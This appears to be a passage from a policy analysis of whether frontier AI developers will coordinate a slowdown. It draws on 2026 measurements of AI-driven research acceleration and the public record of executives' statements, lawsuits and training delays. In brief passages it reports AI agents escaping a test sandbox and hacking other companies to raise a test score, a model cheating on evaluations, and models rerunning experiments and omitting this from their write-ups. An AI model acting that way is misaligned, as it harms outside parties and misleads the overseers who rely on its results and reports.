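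Baker and colleagues estimate the benefit of a coup from how often attempts occur, the regime's strength from how often attempts succeed, and the noise in people's signals from the size of the attempts. If signals were almost perfect, everyone would join a coup that was going to succeed and nobody would join any other. Partial participation and large failed coups are therefore both evidence of noise.

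The data don't include the number of participants, so Baker and colleagues estimate participation from how each coup was described. They assume that a coup described as a conspiracy attracted less than 10 percent of potential participants and that one described as popular attracted more than 90 percent. All 198 conspiracies failed, and 71 of the 82 popular coups succeeded. Of the 559 coups in between, 55 percent succeeded.

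In the simplest version of the model, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.0, the same as the unpredictable variation in regime strength. Someone with such a signal should give it the same weight as the information everyone shares. When the model includes country characteristics, Baker and colleagues put the noise at about 1.75, which would reduce the weight on the private signal to about a quarter. However, their published coefficients for the preferred version imply a value close to 1 for the middle of the period. Both figures are below 2.5, the level above which the model could have several thresholds.

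The method assumes that coups have a single threshold, so this doesn't confirm that they do. The noise estimate also depends heavily on the 559 coups in the middle group. A coup led by part of an army might belong there because of who took part, even if nearly everyone the plotters needed had joined. Stricter definitions of small and large coups generally raise the estimate.

Baker and colleagues also used the model to estimate what would have happened if people had had better information. In a smaller sample of 398 coups, a typical improvement in information reduces the number of large failed coups from three to about one but barely changes the number of successes. The improvement cannot change the number of attempts, because the model makes attempts depend only on the benefit of a coup. The estimate therefore cannot show whether better evidence would lead AI developers to attempt a slowdown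 more often.

Coup plotters resemble AI developers more than students do, since they often belong to organised groups and have a great deal to lose. The method is most useful for AI because it separates whether people want to act from whether they can succeed. In the model, making countries more democratic reduces coup attempts by about 7 percent because there is less to gain from a coup, while a change in regime strength affects only how many attempts succeed. Developers that never try to slow down together may think a slowdown isn't worthwhile, or they may think too few others would join. Stronger evidence of danger could change their minds in the first case, while pledges and backstops would help more in the second. To tell these cases apart with this method, researchers would need a record of many attempted slowdowns and who joined each one, and no such record exists.

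## Measurements: what developers can see of self-acceleration

In the models, a developer's evidence is a single number, its reading of θ. Actual developers have usage logs, test scores, staff surveys and records of training runs, and each company summarises them in its own way. Between September and early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two outside research groups published such figures. AI is clearly doing much more of the work of AI research than it did at the start of the year, but it is much less clear how much this speeds up research or how dangerous the result is.

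### Who does the work

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: the share of the company's research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the figure would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution.

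OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) instead measures how many of the tasks that researchers hand to AI agents are completed. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79 percent for checking on training runs but only 25 percent for writing the complex code that runs finished models.

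The average success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If these were the only two kinds of task, increasing the share of training-run checks from 30 to 50 percent would raise the average from 41 to 52 percent, even if the agents got no better at either.

OpenAI also measures how much its agents work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in the company's September data. In June, agents still worked less than people. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

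The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each, asked them to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this cut the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the human technique. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because agents at OpenAI mostly write code, run evaluations and fix problems, and seldom plan the research.

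### How fast the models are improving

Other measures track the models that the research produces. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before later training teaches it to solve problems or act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures in November (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's loss curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

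A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that research is going seven times as fast, because larger training runs also reduce loss and the steeper trend covers less than a year. Loss also doesn't measure anything that models learn later. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes the difference largely to o3 having more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

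The most direct estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

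METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

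| Source | What it measures | Latest figure | What else could change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research and development led by Claude | 26% | The model that does the rating |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish unaided | 46% | The mix of tasks |
| Owen and Bye | Share of a human technique's gain | 15% for the best model | Copying known methods, lucky reruns |
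| Cotra and colleagues | How fast OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling | 7 times the earlier rate | Larger training runs |
| METR | How fast Anthropic's capability scores are rising | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The choice of tests and models |

### From completed tasks to danger

Estimating θ involves three uncertain steps. A developer has to work out how completed tasks affect the speed of research, how research speed affects AI progress, and how much damage to expect from faster progress.

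Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into this problem, with human code review now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work, as it explains in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). Its researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

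Experts also disagree about how much faster labour speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses three estimates of how much faster people would have to work for AI progress to go twice as fast. The essay's own guess is about 5 times, a model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8, and Anthropic's estimate corresponds to roughly 40. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, making labour four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3 under these estimates. Developers with identical data could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how much their progress has sped up.

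Faster progress is not the same as danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The danger also depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research and whether people can still oversee the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking both, partly by recording how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

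### Private, shared and systematic error

A developer's reading can be wrong in three ways, which affect the game differently:

x = θ + private error + shared error + systematic bias

**Private error** differs between developers and can lead one to slow while the other races. One source is small staff surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A company's choice of method adds more error. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, a wider range than its confidence interval.

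**Shared error** affects everyone who relies on the same test. Suppose two developers have very precise private readings and no other evidence, but their common test reads 2 too low. In the two-developer example, both still slow when their readings reach 6, but θ is then 8. When θ is just below 8, both race and lose nearly 7 each. Comparing results wouldn't reveal the error, because both readings contain it.

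METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task AI can complete, shows how such errors arise. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the test's hardest tasks, which made it hard to say how capable the model was. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or "just a statistical artifact". In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both use versions of Epoch's index, so any flaw in the original could affect both versions.

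**Systematic bias** pushes a measure in the same direction each time. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September success charts left out uncertain outcomes, which would inflate the success rate if most of those tasks had failed. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that their methods would look better by chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Errors can also make AI look less useful, as when Anthropic's February report counted one missing survey response as a negative answer.

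Developers can correct for a bias they know about, but the direction of the bias is often unclear. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. It could also be because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

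### What rivals can see

The figures in the table are public, so each developer knows that its rivals have seen them too, but most of the underlying evidence is not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that, for the October assessment, METR also saw data on training compute and forecasts of a future model's results.

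METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki had a similar concern about showing competitors where OpenAI stood, but decided the need for shared safety measures outweighed it.

A company's public statements can differ from its private beliefs. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, though it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A rival with only the public report would have known that the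 factor was below 2, but not how close it was.

Unreleased models create a similar gap. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Including the company's internal models makes continued acceleration much clearer. Public evidence can therefore lag behind what a developer knows, so its rivals may underestimate how alarmed it already is.

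Loss figures are hard to compare even when companies publish them. OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, which rivals don't have. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly.

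### What it would take to estimate the precisions

Whether there is a single threshold depends partly on how precise private evidence is relative to public evidence. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, or a precision of about 9. But this covers only the statistical error in one index, and it is in units of speed, not θ.

Two teams could estimate private error by independently measuring the same company. If σ is the standard deviation of each team's error, the variance of the difference between their results is 2σ². Differences with a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, would imply a σ of about 0.28. Comparing two companies' measurements of themselves wouldn't work, because one might really be accelerating faster than the other.

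Such a comparison would not reveal shared error, so researchers would have to check past readings against later results. Recording developers' forecasts for their next models and how those models turned out would show how far off the forecasts usually are. To separate the effect of AI from that of more computing power, a company could randomly assign some research teams older models for a few months. Outside evaluators embedded in several companies could collect these data and publish only the size of the errors, which would reveal less about who is ahead than publishing the data themselves.

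None of this would show how much damage a developer should expect at a given speed-up, and no catastrophe has yet occurred that could be used to check. Suppose θ were twice the speed-up. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 would then put θ between 2.6 and 6, where the two developers in the example race. If θ were five times the speed-up, it would be between 6.5 and 15, where they slow down. Nobody knows the right multiple, so nobody can yet tell from these measurements which side of the threshold developers are on.

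## The public record: what developers have said and done

Measurements can't yet show which side of the threshold developers are on, but developers' behaviour is also evidence. Between July and December 2026, the leaders of the largest US developers publicly supported slowing down, and one company delayed a training run.

### Calls for a pause before September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer agreed. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones.

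At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all others paused. Such a statement commits a developer to very little, because in the two-developer example anyone who believed θ was above 1 could honestly make it. Developers acting on precise private evidence don't slow down until θ reaches 6.

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The employees' statement followed in July. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop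 unilaterally". John Schulman signed to help establish common knowledge, and he also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The list of names made it common knowledge that senior people at rival companies were worried. But the signatories asked the government for tools and promised nothing on behalf of their employers, so no company learned what its rivals would do.

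### The Hugging Face incident as a shared signal

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Every developer saw this evidence and knew that the others had seen it. Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI had greatly sped up its own development since about the summer. The reasons concern different parts of θ. Measurements of acceleration show how fast AI is improving, while the incident is evidence of how much damage a given amount of improvement could do. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire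 internet.

A public signal like this can change what developers do even if their private evidence stays the same. In the earlier example with a vague public forecast, raising the forecast from 3 to 9 lowered the threshold for slowing down from 6.6 to 4.7. Two developers with private readings of 5.5 would race before the forecast rose and slow down afterward.

The incident would have a much weaker effect if rivals thought it showed only that OpenAI had been careless. Amodei argues against that interpretation, pointing to milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

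By August, frontier AI development seemed quiet to some observers. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, though developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a few weeks without a major release are weak evidence of restraint.

### Nine hours in September

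In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

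Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. So although the sequence looks like rivals following a leader, the nine hours show when the executives chose to speak, not when the evidence persuaded them.

The endorsements also did not specify what "slow" meant. The clearest immediate commitment was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

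### The lawsuit and the government's response

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order against it. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and Stan notes that it contains no internal documents. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

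Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present the first statement as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and the second as proof of intent. Public statements that help developers expect a joint slowdown can therefore become evidence against them in court. This gives each developer a reason to describe any slowdown as an independent decision, even if the slowdown would last only as long as its rivals also slowed.

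The Trump administration showed little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) calls it the first public indication of the administration's view. In October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

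The government instead offered a voluntary accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and create a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

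*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" Amodei called the accord only "a start". It could make developers' evidence more reliable, but controls and audits don't reduce what a company loses by slowing while its rivals race.

The day before the accord, a group of heads of state called for a stronger measure, international control of frontier AI. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of FLI but insisted that governments must not shield the companies from liability in return.

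### China as the developer outside the agreement

No Chinese developer joined the September endorsements. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Critics of a slowdown, including David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued that it would let China catch up.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that the US lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that lead. He puts the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay by every US developer would use up about 12 to 23 percent of a lead that long.

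In the earlier example with three equal developers, the threshold was θ = 9 when all three might slow. If one of them is certain to race, the other two slow only above θ = 17.5. If that developer is instead far enough behind that each slowing developer loses one unit less of position, the threshold is 12.5. The China argument is therefore a good reason to require stronger evidence before slowing, but it doesn't rule out slowing if the evidence is strong enough. It is also weaker against a short delay than against a long one.

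The US and Chinese governments agreed in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The hotline could give both sides the same evidence about a serious incident, though it doesn't limit anyone's pace.

### Whether any developer slowed down

OpenAI paused training after the July breach, but it was responding to its own security failure, so the pause doesn't show how it would respond to evidence of danger in general. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Altman delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. It also kept releasing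 models, from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

Anthropic showed no clear sign of slowing before November either. METR found in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

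Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining is the clearest case of a developer slowing down, but outsiders can't yet measure its effect. Models released in the autumn had already finished pretraining, so a pause in November would affect releases only months later. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. Embedded evaluators, who have now started work at Anthropic, could settle the question by comparing the company's use of computing power before and after the pause began.

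Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same. By early December, neither Google nor SpaceXAI appeared to have announced a similar delay. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, read this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

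### Four explanations of the September statements

The executives may have endorsed a slowdown for several reasons, and each explanation predicts different behaviour afterwards.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's evidence passed its threshold | Each slows down soon, with or without new rules | Developers keep racing as the evidence grows more alarming |
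| A public signal moved them from one equilibrium to the other | Several slow at about the same time and continue without enforcement | One slows and the others don't follow |
| The statements were cheap talk | Developers talk differently but act the same | Developers take costly steps that outsiders can check |
| The companies wanted favourable regulation | They lobby for rules that protect them and wait for those rules | They slow before any rules exist or support rules that hurt them |

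The timing rules out four independent decisions. If each company had made its decision on a random day within the same three months, the chance of the other three companies choosing the same day as Anthropic would be about one in 730,000. But the remaining three explanations all allow for coordinated statements, so the timing doesn't distinguish between them.

The explanation that a threshold was crossed fits Anthropic better than the others. Amodei cited new evidence, and within three months the company delayed training without any promise from its rivals. However, he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The six-week delay is also a much smaller step than switching from racing to slowing in the model. A developer that can slow slightly may do so on evidence too weak to justify a full slowdown.

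Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. If its rivals believed this, they would know that some evidence could lead Anthropic to slow down alone. The step-by-step argument for slowing requires this as its first step.

The Hugging Face incident and the September essay are public evidence that could shift developers to an equilibrium in which they slow down together. But that shift requires several developers to change what they do, and so far only Anthropic has announced a delay. Executives have become more willing to call for a slowdown. A chief executive who did so alone risked looking weak to investors, and this risk fell once rivals had said the same. Other developers may still follow Anthropic, since by early December they had known of its delay for less than a week.

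**Cheap talk.** A developer benefits when its rivals slow down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself. Its calls for everyone to slow down are therefore weak evidence of its own plans.

Suppose rivals think there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is willing to slow. They expect a willing developer to endorse a slowdown 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one to do so 80 percent of the time, so an endorsement should raise their estimate only to 34 percent. Suppose they also expect a willing developer to delay a training run 50 percent of the time and an unwilling one 5 percent of the time. If the developer then delays a run, their estimate should rise to 84 percent. But if an unwilling developer would have a similar gap in its training schedule 25 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 50 percent. How much Anthropic's delay reveals therefore depends on whether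 it would otherwise have started training in November.

The delay might also have lost Anthropic some investors' support. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin saw the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision, but it gives no sign that they punished Anthropic for it. The delay probably hurt Anthropic mainly by letting its rivals gain ground.

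**A bid for favourable regulation.** According to Berkowitz, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on the night of the endorsements to slow down voluntarily, before any law required it. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". A company that slows without new rules passes this test, and Anthropic has partly done so. But failing it proves much less than Sacks claimed. At θ = 5, two developers that sincerely fear the danger would each race if acting only on their own evidence, yet both would sign a binding agreement to slow. They would have good reason to lobby for rules and to keep racing until they got them.

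The rules a company asks for are more revealing. The broad antitrust exemption would benefit the companies that asked for it. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal AI law to be a minimum that states can exceed and opposes any weakening of liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for weaker liability and a federal law that states could not exceed.

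Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Anthropic could be racing and still sincerely want a slowdown. A LessWrong commenter suggested that Anthropic might expect an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly itself, but only 60 percent if another developer does. A company with those beliefs would want everyone to slow down but would refuse to stop alone.

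For Anthropic, the evidence so far favours a limited response to real concern over pure cheap talk. Nothing the other three companies have done since September clearly shows which explanation fits them. A delay of a stated length by OpenAI or Google, confirmed by outside evaluators, would be much stronger evidence of a joint shift than another endorsement. If the antitrust suit gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents, those might also show whether the companies changed their training plans after 12 September.
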